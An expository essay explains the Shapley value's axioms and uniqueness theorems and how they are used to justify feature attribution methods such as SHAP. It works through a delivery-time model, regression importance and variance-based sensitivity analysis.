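# The Shapley axioms and uniqueness theorems as a justification for feature attribution

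## From cooperative games to model predictions

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature a number, its attribution, as that feature's share of the prediction. For a model that scores loan applications, the attributions indicate how far an applicant's income, age and debts each moved the score. One widely used group of methods is based on the Shapley value, a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in the early 1950s. It comes from cooperative game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what players can gain by acting together and how they might share the gain. The best-known application of the Shapley value to models is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, presented as a common framework for six earlier methods.

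The usual case for the Shapley value rests on a theorem, which shows that it is the only rule satisfying a small set of axioms (conditions that an acceptable division ought to meet).

### Players, coalitions and contributions

A cooperative game consists of a set $N$ of $n$ players and a function $v$ that assigns a number to every subset of players, called a coalition. The number $v(S)$ is what the members of coalition $S$ obtain together. The empty coalition obtains nothing, so $v(\emptyset)=0$. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the idea with a company whose daily profit depends on which employees come to work. To divide the profit by the Shapley value, the company has to know what it would have earned with every group of employees, including groups that never worked together.

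Suppose a company has two employees, A and B. Alone, A earns the company $v(A)=4$ and B earns it $v(B)=2$. Together they earn $v(AB)=12$.

A player's marginal contribution to a coalition is the change in $v$ when the player joins it, $v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)$. A contributes 4 alone and 10 when joining B. B contributes 2 alone and 8 when joining A. The company cannot pay each of them what they add by joining the other, because that totals 18 and it has only 12. If it pays each what they earn alone, it pays out only 6 of the 12.

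The Shapley value avoids this by having the players arrive one at a time. Each receives whatever they add on arrival, and their final share is the average of these amounts over all possible orders.

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| B, then A | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Average | 7 | 5 | 12 |

So A's Shapley value is 7 and B's is 5. In general, if $P_i(\pi)$ is the set of players who arrive before $i$ in the order $\pi$,

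$$\phi_i(v)=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\bigl[v(P_i(\pi)\cup\{i\})-v(P_i(\pi))\bigr].$$

That is the ordering form. The subset form runs over coalitions instead of orders:

$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) shows that the two agree by counting orders. The members of $S$ can be arranged in $|S|!$ ways before $i$, and the remaining players in $(n-|S|-1)!$ ways after $i$, so $S$ is exactly the group that precedes $i$ in $|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!$ of the $n!$ orders. The fraction is therefore the probability that exactly the members of $S$ precede $i$ in a uniformly random order. With three players, a player's contribution has weight 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each of the two one-player coalitions, and 1/3 for the remaining pair, so each coalition size has a total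 weight of 1/3. The number of coalitions doubles with each extra player, and Sarpong and Commey regard exact calculation as generally infeasible beyond about 20 players.

### The axioms for people sharing a payoff

A sharing rule $\phi$ is any recipe that turns every game into one number per player. The axioms are conditions on the rule.

- *Efficiency.* The shares sum to what all the players obtain together: $\sum_i \phi_i(v)=v(N)$.
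- *Symmetry.* If $v(S\cup\{i\})=v(S\cup\{j\})$ for every coalition $S$ that contains neither $i$ nor $j$, then $\phi_i(v)=\phi_j(v)$.
- *Dummy* (or null player). If $v(S\cup\{i\})=v(S)$ for every coalition $S$ without $i$, then $\phi_i(v)=0$.
- *Additivity.* If $v+w$ is the game in which each coalition obtains $v(S)+w(S)$, then $\phi_i(v+w)=\phi_i(v)+\phi_i(w)$. Linearity extends this to multiples: $\phi_i(cv)=c\,\phi_i(v)$ for any number $c$.

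For the two employees, efficiency means that their total pay equals the profit. If the company hires a third person, C, who never changes the profit, C must receive nothing under the dummy axiom, which rules out an equal split of 4 each.

Additivity means that each employee receives the same total whether the company divides its earnings every day or pools several days and divides them once. Suppose the figures above are Monday's. On Tuesday, A alone earns 1, B alone earns 3 and together they earn 4. Each adds the same amount whether or not the other is present, so their Shapley values are 1 and 3. Over the two days combined, either employee alone earns 5 and the pair earns 16. The two are now interchangeable, so symmetry and efficiency give them 8 each. Adding their Monday and Tuesday shares gives the same result (7 + 1 and 5 + 3).

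Authors count the axioms differently. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* entry lists three and credits them to Shapley. Its efficiency axiom applies to any group $T$ that accounts for everything, meaning $v(S)=v(S\cap T)$ for every $S$, and requires the members of $T$ to share exactly $v(T)$. Taking $T$ to be all the players gives ordinary efficiency. If C is a dummy, the group without C also accounts for everything, so the others share the full amount and C gets zero, which makes a separate dummy axiom unnecessary. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, also list three, but they leave out efficiency because they assume from the start that the rule allocates the total.

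### Turning a model into a game

Chen and colleagues open their account of Shapley explanations with the heading "Machine learning models are not coalitional games". A coalitional game is defined for any subset of its players, but most models give no output when a feature value is missing.

Consider the model

$$f(A,B)=10+4A+2B+6AB,$$

where A and B are each 0 or 1. One can read $f$ as an estimated delivery time in minutes, A as rain and B as rush hour. A dry, quiet trip takes 10 minutes, rain adds 4, rush hour adds 2, and the two together add a further 6. The input to explain is $(1,1)$, a wet rush hour, for which the estimate is 22. Three steps make a game of it.

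1. The features become the players. A coalition is a set of features that count as present, and a present feature has the value it has in the input, here 1.
2. A rule fills in the absent features. In this example the rule uses a baseline, a reference input whose values stand in for whatever is absent. With baseline $(0,0)$, the coalition that contains only A corresponds to the input $(1,0)$.
3. Subtract the base value, which is the output with every feature absent, here $f(0,0)=10$. The empty coalition then has value zero, as the definition of a game requires.

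| Present features | Input to the model | Output | $v$ (output minus 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 10 | 0 |
| A | (1, 0) | 14 | 4 |
| B | (0, 1) | 12 | 2 |
| A and B | (1, 1) | 22 | 12 |

The numbers are the same as in the employees' Monday example. Rain receives 7 minutes and rush hour 5, so with the base value the estimate is 10 + 7 + 5 = 22 minutes.

The amount to divide is the 12 minutes by which this prediction exceeds the base value. Merrick and Taly (2019) point out in *The Explanation Game* that if the attributions must add up to this difference, efficiency requires the coalition of all features to have exactly that value. Chen and colleagues leave the base value inside $v$, which gives the same attributions because every marginal contribution is a difference and the constant cancels. Lundberg and Lee picture the attributions as steps from the base value to the prediction.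 If rain comes first, the estimate goes from 10 to 14 to 22 minutes, and if rush hour comes first, it goes from 10 to 12 to 22. SHAP averages each feature's steps over the possible orders.

A model with several outputs defines one such game per output. Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026) prove in *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* that any rule satisfying the four axioms for vectors of payoffs must treat each output separately.

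*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) describes three common rules for handling absent features, including using a baseline. Here, $x$ is the input, $b$ is the baseline, $X$ is a random input from the data, and $\bar S$ is the set of features outside $S$.

- *Baseline:* absent features take their values from one reference input, so $v(S)=f(x_S,b_{\bar S})-f(b)$.
- *Marginal expectation:* average the output over values of the absent features drawn from the data without regard to the present ones, so $v(S)=\mathbb{E}[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})]-\mathbb{E}[f(X)]$.
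- *Conditional expectation:* average the output over the values that the absent features take when the present ones are as in $x$, so $v(S)=\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S]-\mathbb{E}[f(X)]$.

Suppose a quarter of all deliveries fall in rush hour, but half of the rainy ones do. With only rain present, the model's output before subtraction is 14 under the baseline rule, 16 under the marginal rule and 18 under the conditional rule, so one prediction can give rise to three different games.

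### The axioms for features sharing a prediction

Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, restate the axioms for models and give a reason for each. They regard efficiency, which requires the attributions to sum to $f(x)-f(b)$, as "part of the framing" of the problem, because someone who asks for an attribution wants the whole difference accounted for. The dummy axiom assigns zero to a feature that the model never refers to. Symmetry assigns equal attributions to two features if swapping them leaves the function unchanged and their values are equal to each other in the input and also in the baseline. For linearity, they argue that an attribution already forces a linear summary onto the model, so it should preserve whatever linear structure the model has.

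The delivery model also illustrates these axioms. If the company records the colour of the van but $f$ does not depend on it, colour receives zero. If a second model estimates handling time as $g=A+3B$, its game is the same as the employees' Tuesday game, with attributions of 1 and 3. The combined estimate $f+g=10+5A+5B+6AB$ is symmetric in rain and rush hour, so each receives 8.

The two sets of axioms differ slightly because Shapley's theorem is about $v$, while the restated axioms are about $f$. A feature that $f$ ignores is also a dummy in $v$ under the baseline rule, but not necessarily under conditional expectations.

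### The argument for Shapley attributions

The justification now fits into four lines.

1. An explanation of a prediction should divide the prediction, less the base value, among the features.
2. The division should satisfy efficiency, symmetry, dummy and additivity.
3. Only the Shapley value satisfies all four.
4. So an explanation should give each feature its Shapley value.

Lundberg and Lee argued this way in 2017, but replaced the four axioms with their own list (local accuracy, missingness and consistency). Biccari and colleagues still argued this way in 2026, saying that the axioms supply "a principled notion of fairness and consistency" and set SHAP apart from heuristic methods. *llmSHAP* (2025), which applies the Shapley value to language models, uses the axioms more modestly, as "guiding desiderata" for its later analyses.

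The Shapley value is provably the only rule that satisfies the axioms, and nobody in this debate disputes that. Using it to explain a prediction assumes that an explanation should divide something into shares, which is a claim about what explanations are for. Chen and colleagues mention other kinds of explanation, including counterfactuals (what would have to change for the output to change) and exemplars (similar cases), neither of which assigns shares. The argument also assumes, without stating it, that there is one right game to apply the rule to. Merrick and Taly compared several methods that are all motivated by the uniqueness of the Shapley value and found that they gave the same input significantly different attributions, because each builds its game differently.

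Kumar and colleagues treat the mathematical properties as one of two justifications for these methods. The other is that the methods serve the purposes for which people want explanations, and they find that the methods fall short there. This second justification needs its own support, because a proof about the rule cannot establish that its output is useful to anyone.

### Fairness when nobody is paid

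Shapley's own aim was closer to valuation than to justice. A textbook chapter, *The Shapley Value* (2007), quotes his reasoning that players need to be able to evaluate "the prospect of having to play a game". Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, likewise defines the value as an "a priori evaluation of the prospects of a player". Employee B can use such a figure to decide whether to join A's company. B earns 2 working alone and the Shapley value of joining is 5, so B should join, but would have reason to leave if A offered 1. The rush hour feature has no such decision to make, because it receives no wages, has no alternatives and cannot withdraw from the prediction. The 2 in its row of the table is the model's output for a hypothetical dry rush hour, minus 10.

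Even among people, contribution is only one standard of fairness. *Fair Division by Contribution* (2026) discusses it alongside proportional and egalitarian criteria and envy-freeness (nobody prefers another's share), and notes that the Shapley value has received comparatively little attention in the fair-division literature. An employer who pays A and B 6 each because both worked a full day is applying a different standard. An employer who always splits pay equally also pays the idle C, and so rejects the dummy axiom.

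For features, then, "fair" needs another meaning, and the most plausible one is that the explanation does not mislead its reader. A positive attribution for the colour of the van would wrongly suggest that the model uses it, and unequal attributions for two features that the model treats alike would suggest a difference that does not exist. These are good reasons for the dummy and symmetry axioms, but they concern accuracy rather than what any feature is owed. The case for efficiency changes more. A company that pays out less than it earned has kept money from somebody. An explanation that reports 4 minutes for rain, 2 for rush hour and 6 for their interaction deprives nobody, and it still accounts for all 12 minutes even though the two single-feature figures sum to only 6.

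## Why the axioms leave only one formula

In 1953, Shapley published a proof that only the Shapley value satisfies all four axioms. The proof splits a game into a sum of games so simple that efficiency, symmetry and dummy determine how to divide each one. By additivity, a player's share of the original game is the sum of their shares of the simple games.

### Taking a game apart

Each piece is a multiple of a unanimity game. The unanimity game $u_T$ of a coalition $T$ assigns 1 to every coalition that includes all of $T$ and 0 to every other coalition. In the delivery example, $u_{AB}$ is 1 only when rain and rush hour are both present, and $u_A$ is 1 whenever rain is present.

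The multiple of $u_S$ that a game contains is the dividend of $S$, the part of $v$ that appears only when all members of $S$ are present. To calculate it, take $v(S)$ and subtract the dividends of all the smaller coalitions inside $S$:

$$d(S)=v(S)-\sum_{R\subsetneq S}d(R),\qquad d(\emptyset)=0.$$

Rain alone adds 4 minutes and rush hour alone adds 2, so these are their dividends. Together they add 12 minutes, so the pair's dividend is 12 − 4 − 2 = 6. The three dividends are also the coefficients of $A$, $B$ and $AB$ in the delivery model. Dividends can be negative. If rain and rush hour each added 5 minutes alone but only 8 together, the pair's dividend would be −2.

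Every game is the sum of its pieces,

$$v=\sum_{T\subseteq N}d(T)\,u_T.$$

This holds because only the pieces with $T\subseteq S$ have nonzero value for a coalition $S$, so the right-hand side is the sum of the dividends inside $S$, which equals $v(S)$ by the definition of $d(S)$. The weights are unique because the values of single players fix the weights of the one-player pieces, the values of pairs then fix the weights of the two-player pieces, and so on for larger coalitions.

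The inclusion-exclusion principle, which Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, use for this purpose, gives each dividend directly from $v$:

$$d(S)=\sum_{L\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|L|}\,v(L).$$

For three players, this means taking the value of all three, subtracting the values of the three pairs and adding back the values of the three single players. Gevaert and Saeys give an example with three players, and this section adds the dividends to it.

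| Coalition | $v$ | Dividend |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 1, 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 1, 3 | 5 | 0 |
| 2, 3 | 7 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 8 | 0 |

Players 2 and 3 produce 1 extra when they are together, and no other group produces anything beyond what its members produce alone.

### Dividing the pieces

Now take a single piece $c\,u_T$, where $c$ is any number, positive or negative, and consider any rule that satisfies the axioms.

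1. A player outside $T$ never changes the value of a coalition, because joining cannot complete $T$. By the dummy axiom this player receives 0.
2. Take two members $i$ and $j$ of $T$ and a coalition that contains neither. If $i$ joins, $j$ is still missing, and if $j$ joins, $i$ is still missing, so the coalition is worth 0 either way. By symmetry $i$ and $j$ receive the same.
3. All the players together obtain $c$. By efficiency the members of $T$ share exactly $c$, so each receives $c/|T|$.

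Additivity then gives the shares in the whole game:

$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{T\ni i}\frac{d(T)}{|T|}.$$

Each dividend is split equally among the members of its coalition. Rain's share is 7 minutes, its own 4 plus half of the joint 6. Rush hour's share is 5 minutes, its own 2 plus the other half. In the three-player game, the shares are 1, 2.5 and 4.5. The proof uses additivity but not the stronger linearity, because the three steps already cover every multiple $c$.

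The argument so far proves that at most one rule can satisfy the axioms. The Shapley value does satisfy them, which is easy to check using the ordering form from the previous section. In any order, the players' contributions add up to $v(N)$, so their averages do too. A dummy contributes nothing in any order. Each player's contribution in $v+w$ is the sum of its contributions in $v$ and in $w$. For symmetry, swapping the places of $i$ and $j$ pairs each order with another. If the two players are interchangeable, $i$ contributes in the first order exactly what $j$ contributes in the second, so their averages are equal.

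The dividend formula and the average over orders must therefore agree. We can also see this directly. In any order, the last member of $T$ to arrive completes the coalition and receives its whole dividend. Each member is last equally often, so averaging over all orders splits the dividend equally. In the delivery example, the 6 joint minutes go to whichever feature comes second.

### Rules that break one axiom

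None of the four axioms is redundant, because for each one, some rule other than the Shapley value satisfies the other three.

| Rule | A and B on Monday | Axiom it breaks | A case where it breaks the axiom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give everyone zero | 0 and 0 | Efficiency | The company keeps all 12 |
| Pay marginal contributions in the fixed order A, B | 4 and 8 | Symmetry | Over Monday and Tuesday combined, A and B are interchangeable but receive 5 and 11 |
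| Split equally among all players | 6 and 6 | Dummy | The idle C receives 4 |
| Split equally among the players who are not dummies | 6 and 6 | Additivity | Dividing Monday piece by piece gives 7 and 5 |

The last rule pays out everything, gives dummies nothing, and treats interchangeable players alike, since a player who is interchangeable with a dummy is also a dummy. But the payments change if the company divides Monday's three pieces separately. A gets all of the piece worth 4, where B is a dummy, and B gets all of the piece worth 2, where A is a dummy. Neither is a dummy in the piece worth 6, so each gets 3. The totals are 7 for A and 5 for B, whereas the same rule applied to the whole of Monday pays each of them 6.

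Some rival formulas break more than one axiom. Gevaert and Saeys mention a rule that gives each player the average value of the coalitions containing that player. In their three-player game, the players receive 4.25, 5 and 6. These add up to 15.25, but only 8 is available, so the rule breaks efficiency. It also breaks the dummy axiom, because it gives dummy players credit for value that other members of their coalitions contribute.

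Without the dummy axiom, the other three axioms allow a large family of rules. *Characterizing the ELS Values* (2025) studies this family, which includes the equal split and the centre-of-imputation-set value. The second rule gives each player what they earn alone plus an equal share of whatever is left over. For A and B on Monday, it gives 4 + 3 and 2 + 3, the same as the Shapley value, but the two rules can differ when there are more players. If C is also on the staff, the leftover 6 splits three ways, and A, B and C get 6, 4 and 2.

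### Young's theorem

Basteck and Huettner (2023), in *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value*, call additivity a desirable technical property whose normative appeal is arguably weaker than that of the other axioms. A uniqueness proof that doesn't need additivity therefore strengthens the case for the Shapley value. Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, found one that also drops the dummy axiom. He replaced both axioms with strong monotonicity: if a player's marginal contribution to every coalition is at least as large in game $v$ as in game $w$, the player's share in $v$ is at least as large as in $w$. Only the Shapley value satisfies efficiency, symmetry and strong monotonicity.

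Suppose a new version of the delivery model adds 8 minutes for rush hour alone instead of 2, while rain still adds 4 minutes on a quiet day and 10 in rush hour. The total to divide rises from 12 to 18, so an equal split would raise rain's attribution from 6 to 9. Strong monotonicity rules this out, because a feature's attribution can rise only if at least one of its contributions rises, and fall only if at least one falls. Rain's contributions are unchanged, so its attribution must be too. The Shapley value leaves rain at 7 and raises rush hour from 5 to 11.

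Nimrod Megiddo had earlier proposed a weaker condition, under which no player's share may fall if the only change is that all the players together obtain more. Splitting the total equally also satisfies this condition, efficiency and symmetry, so these three conditions do not single out the Shapley value.

Young's proof begins by deriving the dummy axiom. In the game where every coalition is worth zero, all players are interchangeable and the total is zero, so everyone receives zero. A dummy's marginal contributions in any other game are all zero, as they are in this one, so it must also receive zero.

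The rest of the proof is by induction on the number of pieces in the game, meaning its non-zero dividends. This version of the induction covers all games. Suppose the rule agrees with the Shapley value on every game with fewer pieces than $v$.

1. Take a player $i$ who is missing from at least one piece. Delete every piece that does not include $i$. This leaves $i$'s marginal contributions as they were, because $i$ was a dummy in the deleted pieces. The smaller game has fewer pieces, so there the rule gives $i$ the Shapley value, which is $i$'s part of each remaining dividend. By strong monotonicity $i$ receives the same in $v$, and this is also $i$'s Shapley value in $v$.
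2. The players who belong to every piece are interchangeable, because no piece is worth anything until all of them are present. By symmetry they receive equal shares, and by efficiency they receive exactly what the others leave. The same is true of their Shapley values, so the two agree.

The running example needs two such deletions.

| Game | A alone | B alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full game | 4 | 2 | 12 |
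| Without B's own dividend | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Joint dividend only | 0 | 0 | 6 |

In the last game, A and B are interchangeable, so each receives 3. B makes the same contributions in the last and middle games, 0 alone and 6 when joining A, so B also receives 3 in the middle game. That leaves 7 of the 10 for A. A makes the same contributions in the middle and full games, 4 alone and 10 when joining B, so A also receives 7 in the full game. That leaves 5 for B.

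Pintér (2015), in *Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value*, proves the theorem without dividends by changing the game step by step to make more players interchangeable. In one example, three players earn nothing alone. Players 1 and 2 together earn 3, players 1 and 3 earn 1, players 2 and 3 earn 2, and all three earn 3. To find player 2's share, he first raises what players 1 and 3 earn together to 2 and what all three earn to 4. Player 2's contributions, and therefore player 2's share, stay the same, but players 1 and 2 are now interchangeable. He then lowers what players 1 and 2 earn together to 2 and what all three earn to 3. This does not change player 3's contributions, and it makes all three players interchangeable, with a share of 1 each. Player 3 therefore also receives 1 in the second game, where players 1 and 2 split the remaining 3 equally. Player 2 receives 1.5 in that game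 and so also in the original.

### What the proof uses

Each step in both proofs compares two games in which some player's contributions are identical, so neither proof uses the case where a player's contributions rise. Young points out that the proof therefore needs only the assumption that a player's value depends only on that player's own marginal contributions, a condition now called marginality. Basteck and Huettner quote a later article in which Young calls it "a type of independence condition rather than a monotonicity condition". They also restate it in terms of dividends, so that a player's share may depend only on the dividends of coalitions that include the player. In the delivery model, rain's attribution may depend on the 4 and the 6, but not on the 2.

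Shapley's axioms imply this condition. If a player contributes the same in $v$ and in $w$, the player is a dummy in the difference $v-w$ and receives nothing there, so by linearity the player's shares in $v$ and $w$ are equal. Young judged marginality much weaker than dummy and linearity combined, and only slightly stronger than dummy alone. A fuller use of efficiency and symmetry makes up for the weaker condition. Hart (1990), in *Advances in Value Theory*, finds it unsurprising that the dummy axiom follows from Young's conditions, but surprising that additivity does.

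Symmetry is still necessary, because a rule that adds A and B in a fixed order and credits each with its marginal contribution is efficient and strongly monotonic but is not the Shapley value. This matters for SHAP because Lundberg and Lee based their uniqueness theorem on Young's.

Marginality can also seem too strict. Basteck and Huettner observe that it makes a player's payoff independent of everything else in the economy, which may be hard to accept when the total changes dramatically. If B became ten times as productive alone, A's pay would stay at 7 while the company's profit more than doubled, and an employee might object to that. The objection is weaker for an explanation in minutes, where there is no obvious reason why rain's figure should change just because rush hour by itself now causes longer delays.

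A theorem by Casajus and Huettner, which Basteck and Huettner report, uses a weaker condition than Young's. It requires only that a player's share not fall when neither the player's contributions nor the total falls. Together with efficiency and symmetry, and for any number of players other than two, this condition leaves only the mixtures of the Shapley value and the equal split, including each one alone. Adding the dummy axiom leaves only the Shapley value, since every other mixture gives a dummy a share whenever the total is not zero. The dummy axiom is therefore dispensable only for someone who accepts Young's full condition.

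Basteck and Huettner's own replacement for additivity is motivated by a case closer to model explanation. They imagine a pharmaceutical company that wants the features describing its treatment to look important in a model of patients' health. The company might re-engineer those features to shift explanatory worth from one to another. Under their condition, reallocation-proofness, a group cannot gain in total from such a shift if its joint value and the contributions of everyone outside it stay the same. Together with efficiency, symmetry, dummy and a mild monotonicity condition for groups, reallocation-proofness singles out the Shapley value for any number of players except two. A group can still raise its total by changing how its members interact with outside features. The only efficient and symmetric rule that also prevents this is the equal split, which ignores everything except the total.

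### Which games the rule has to cover

All these theorems are about rules that must divide every game in some class. For the employees' Monday game alone, efficiency requires only that the two shares sum to 12. Symmetry and dummy do not apply, because A and B are not interchangeable and neither is a dummy. Additivity and strong monotonicity relate one game to another. The split could therefore be either 6 and 6 or 12 and 0 and still meet every requirement that concerns this game only.

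The problem with 6 and 6 appears only in other games. Suppose a rule satisfies efficiency and marginality and gives A 6 on Monday. In the middle game of the table above, A's contributions are the same as on Monday, so A again receives 6, which leaves 4 for B. In the last game, B's contributions are the same as in the middle one, so B receives 4 and A receives 2. But A and B are interchangeable there, so the rule breaks symmetry. Anyone who uses Young's theorem to defend 7 and 5 for a single delivery estimate is relying on how the rule would divide credit in other models, including one that may never be built, in which rush hour makes no difference on a dry day.

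It therefore matters which games the class contains. Shapley's 1953 theorem was about superadditive games, in which two groups with no member in common obtain at least as much together as they do separately. This is a natural assumption for a company, because two groups that join can always carry on as before. Features often violate it. For example, rain and rush hour would violate it if each added 5 minutes alone but they added only 8 together. *On the uniqueness of the Shapley value* (Dubey, 1975) gives a simpler proof that covers the class of all games, which is the version needed for feature attribution.

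The restriction to superadditive games also makes the proof slightly harder. A negative multiple of $u_T$ is not superadditive when $T$ has two or more members, so a rule for superadditive games may not cover it. Moving the negative pieces to the other side of the equation solves this. The game plus those pieces, with their signs reversed, then equals the sum of the positive pieces. Every game in this equation is superadditive, so additivity applies to both sides.

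Young's 1982 working paper also assumes superadditive games. Its induction starts from a game in which all players are interchangeable and subtracts positive multiples of unanimity games. If the resulting game is superadditive, it remains so when one of the subtracted terms is removed, so the argument stays within that class. According to Pintér, Young's published article, *Monotonic solutions of cooperative games* (1985), covers the class of all games and shows that the result also holds for superadditive games.

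Uniqueness can fail in smaller classes of games. Pintér gives the example of strictly monotone games, in which a larger coalition is always worth more than any coalition inside it. Shapley's axioms do not determine a single rule for these games, because every player always adds something, so no game in the class has a dummy and the equal split satisfies all four axioms. Young's axioms still determine the Shapley value in this class, because the equal split fails strong monotonicity.

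In a simple game, every coalition is worth either 0 or 1. Dubey found that Shapley's axioms determine a unique formula for the class of all simple games, but not for the class of monotonic ones, in which a coalition never loses value when someone joins. Unless every coalition in a monotonic simple game is worth 0, all the players together are worth 1. The sum of two such games is worth 2 to all the players, so it lies outside the class and additivity doesn't constrain the formula. Dubey restored uniqueness by changing one of the axioms. A yes/no classifier produces a monotonic simple game if it outputs no when every feature is absent and adding a feature never turns a yes into a no.

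The class does not have to be enormous, however. *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) proves that the axioms determine a game's Shapley value if they hold for the game, its subgames and every game obtained by adding and subtracting these. A subgame counts only the members of one chosen coalition. In the delivery example, the subgame for rain is the piece worth 4 and the subgame for rush hour is the piece worth 2. Subtracting both from the full game leaves the joint piece worth 6. The game and its subgames therefore provide all the pieces that Shapley's proof requires, so a person explaining one prediction can rely on the theorem without applying the axioms to unrelated models.

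A construction by Hart and Mas-Colell, which Hart describes in his 1990 survey, also uses only a game and its subgames. It assigns each game a single number $P$, its potential, and each player receives the amount by which the potential falls when that player leaves. The only requirement is that these amounts add up to the value of the game. Only one set of potentials meets this requirement for the game and all its subgames, and it yields the Shapley value. The potential is 0 with no features, and it must be 4 with rain alone and 2 with rush hour alone. With both features, the requirement is $(P-2)+(P-4)=12$, so $P=9$. Rain then receives 9 − 2 = 7 and rush hour 9 − 4 = 5.

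## Shapley values in regression and model explanation before SHAP

Statisticians first used the Shapley formula without its axioms. In 1980, Lindeman, Merenda and Gold proposed measuring a predictor's importance in a linear regression by how much it raises $R^2$, the proportion of the outcome's variance that the regression explains, averaged over all orders in which the predictors can enter. Acemoglu, Kleiber and Urban (2026), in *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models*, describe this as an implicit use of the Shapley value. The predictors are the players, and $v(S)$ is the $R^2$ of a regression that uses only the predictors in $S$, so removing a predictor means fitting a new regression without it.

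### Dividing the fit of a regression

Suppose a company regresses delivery time on distance and the number of traffic lights along the route. All three variables have variance 1, the predictors have a correlation of 0.5, and their coefficients are 0.6 for distance and 0.2 for lights. Distance alone explains 0.49 of the variance, lights alone explain 0.25, and both together explain 0.52.

| Order of entry | Distance adds | Lights add | $R^2$ |
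|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, then lights | 0.49 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| Lights, then distance | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| Average | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.52 |

Grömping, in *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition*, derives a formula for the two-predictor case. With variances of 1, coefficients $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ and correlation $\rho$, the first predictor's share is

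$$\beta_1^2+\beta_1\beta_2\rho+\tfrac12(\beta_2^2-\beta_1^2)\rho^2.$$

For distance, this is 0.36 + 0.06 − 0.04. Each predictor is assigned its squared coefficient plus half of the joint term, and then 0.04 is moved from the stronger predictor to the weaker one. If the predictors were uncorrelated, the last two terms would be zero and the order of entry would not matter.

The statistician William Kruskal made a slightly different version of the idea better known in 1987. If the predictors have a known, relevant order, he thought it relatively acceptable to credit each in turn with the proportion of the remaining variance that it explains. If they don't, he proposed averaging these proportions over all orders. In the example, lights entering second explain 0.03 of the remaining 0.51, or about 0.06. The averages are about 0.43 for distance and 0.15 for lights, which sum to 0.58 instead of 0.52,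 so Kruskal's version is not efficient.

Other researchers reinvented the 1980 method as "hierarchical partitioning" and "dominance analysis". Stufken pointed out in 1992 that hierarchical partitioning computes the Shapley value. In *Analysis of regression in game theory approach*, Lipovetsky and Conklin (2001) derived the same calculation from game theory, apparently without knowing the earlier work. They were addressing multicollinearity, or strong correlation among predictors. An older decomposition of $R^2$ multiplies each coefficient by the predictor's correlation with the outcome, and under multicollinearity it can make a useful predictor appear to contribute a negative amount. If the coefficients were 0.9 and −0.2, lights would still have a correlation of 0.25 with delivery time, but the older method would give them −0.05. Their Shapley share is about 0.05, and it cannot be negative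 because adding a predictor never lowers $R^2$. This guarantee comes from using $R^2$ to define the game rather than from the axioms, under which a player whose contributions are negative gets a negative Shapley value.

Pintér, in *Regression games*, takes the repeated discovery as clear evidence that the idea arises naturally and independently of game theory. The repetition is better evidence for averaging over orders than for the axioms, which the earlier authors did not use. In later work, Huettner and Sunder's *Axiomatic arguments for decomposing goodness of fit* recommends Shapley shares because of the axioms, and Pintér applies Young's three conditions to regression. One of these, strong monotonicity, means that a predictor should receive more credit in a regression where it performs better.

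Pintér also had to check that uniqueness holds for regression games, the games that regressions can produce. Shapley's proof relies on games that no regression generates, such as the unanimity game for two predictors, in which neither predictor explains anything alone but the two together do. If neither predictor is correlated with the outcome, no linear combination of them is either. Using an earlier result of his own, Pintér shows that the Shapley value is still the only solution that satisfies Young's conditions on regression games.

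### A predictor with a zero coefficient

If the coefficients are instead 0.8 for distance and 0 for lights, distance alone explains 0.64 of the variance, and adding lights does not improve the fit. But lights alone explain 0.16 because they are correlated with distance, which gives them a Shapley share of 0.08. This does not violate the dummy axiom, since lights contribute when added to the empty coalition.

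In 2005, Feldman proposed a rival method that gives a predictor with a zero coefficient a share of zero, because he considered such a predictor spurious. His method also averages over orders of the predictors, but it weights the orders according to the data and puts predictors with zero coefficients last. With the original coefficients of 0.6 and 0.2, it gives distance a share of about 0.47 and lights 0.05. The method is not additive, because its weights change with the game.

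Grömping agrees with Feldman when the aim is prediction, but not when the aim is to understand causes. If distance causes the delays and longer routes just happen to have more lights, a zero for lights is reasonable. But if longer routes take more time only because they have more lights, distance has the zero coefficient, even though shortening the route would speed up deliveries. We can't tell from the regression which case is true. The dummy axiom doesn't settle the dispute either, because both methods satisfy it.

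*Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021) raises a more basic objection by questioning why every submodel should count towards a predictor's importance. In the example, the credit for lights comes entirely from a regression without distance, and a company that records distances has no reason to use that regression. The Shapley axioms do not answer this objection, because they take the values of all coalitions as given.

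### Dividing the variance of a function

Sensitivity analysis asks which uncertain inputs account for the variation in a function's output, often the output of a computer simulation. In 2014, the statistician Art Owen applied the Shapley value to this question, with variance explained as the value of a coalition:

$$v(S)=\operatorname{Var}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_S]\bigr).$$

The function stays fixed, so the analyst doesn't need to fit a new model. For each setting of the known inputs, they average the output over the unknown inputs, then measure how much this average varies from one setting to another.

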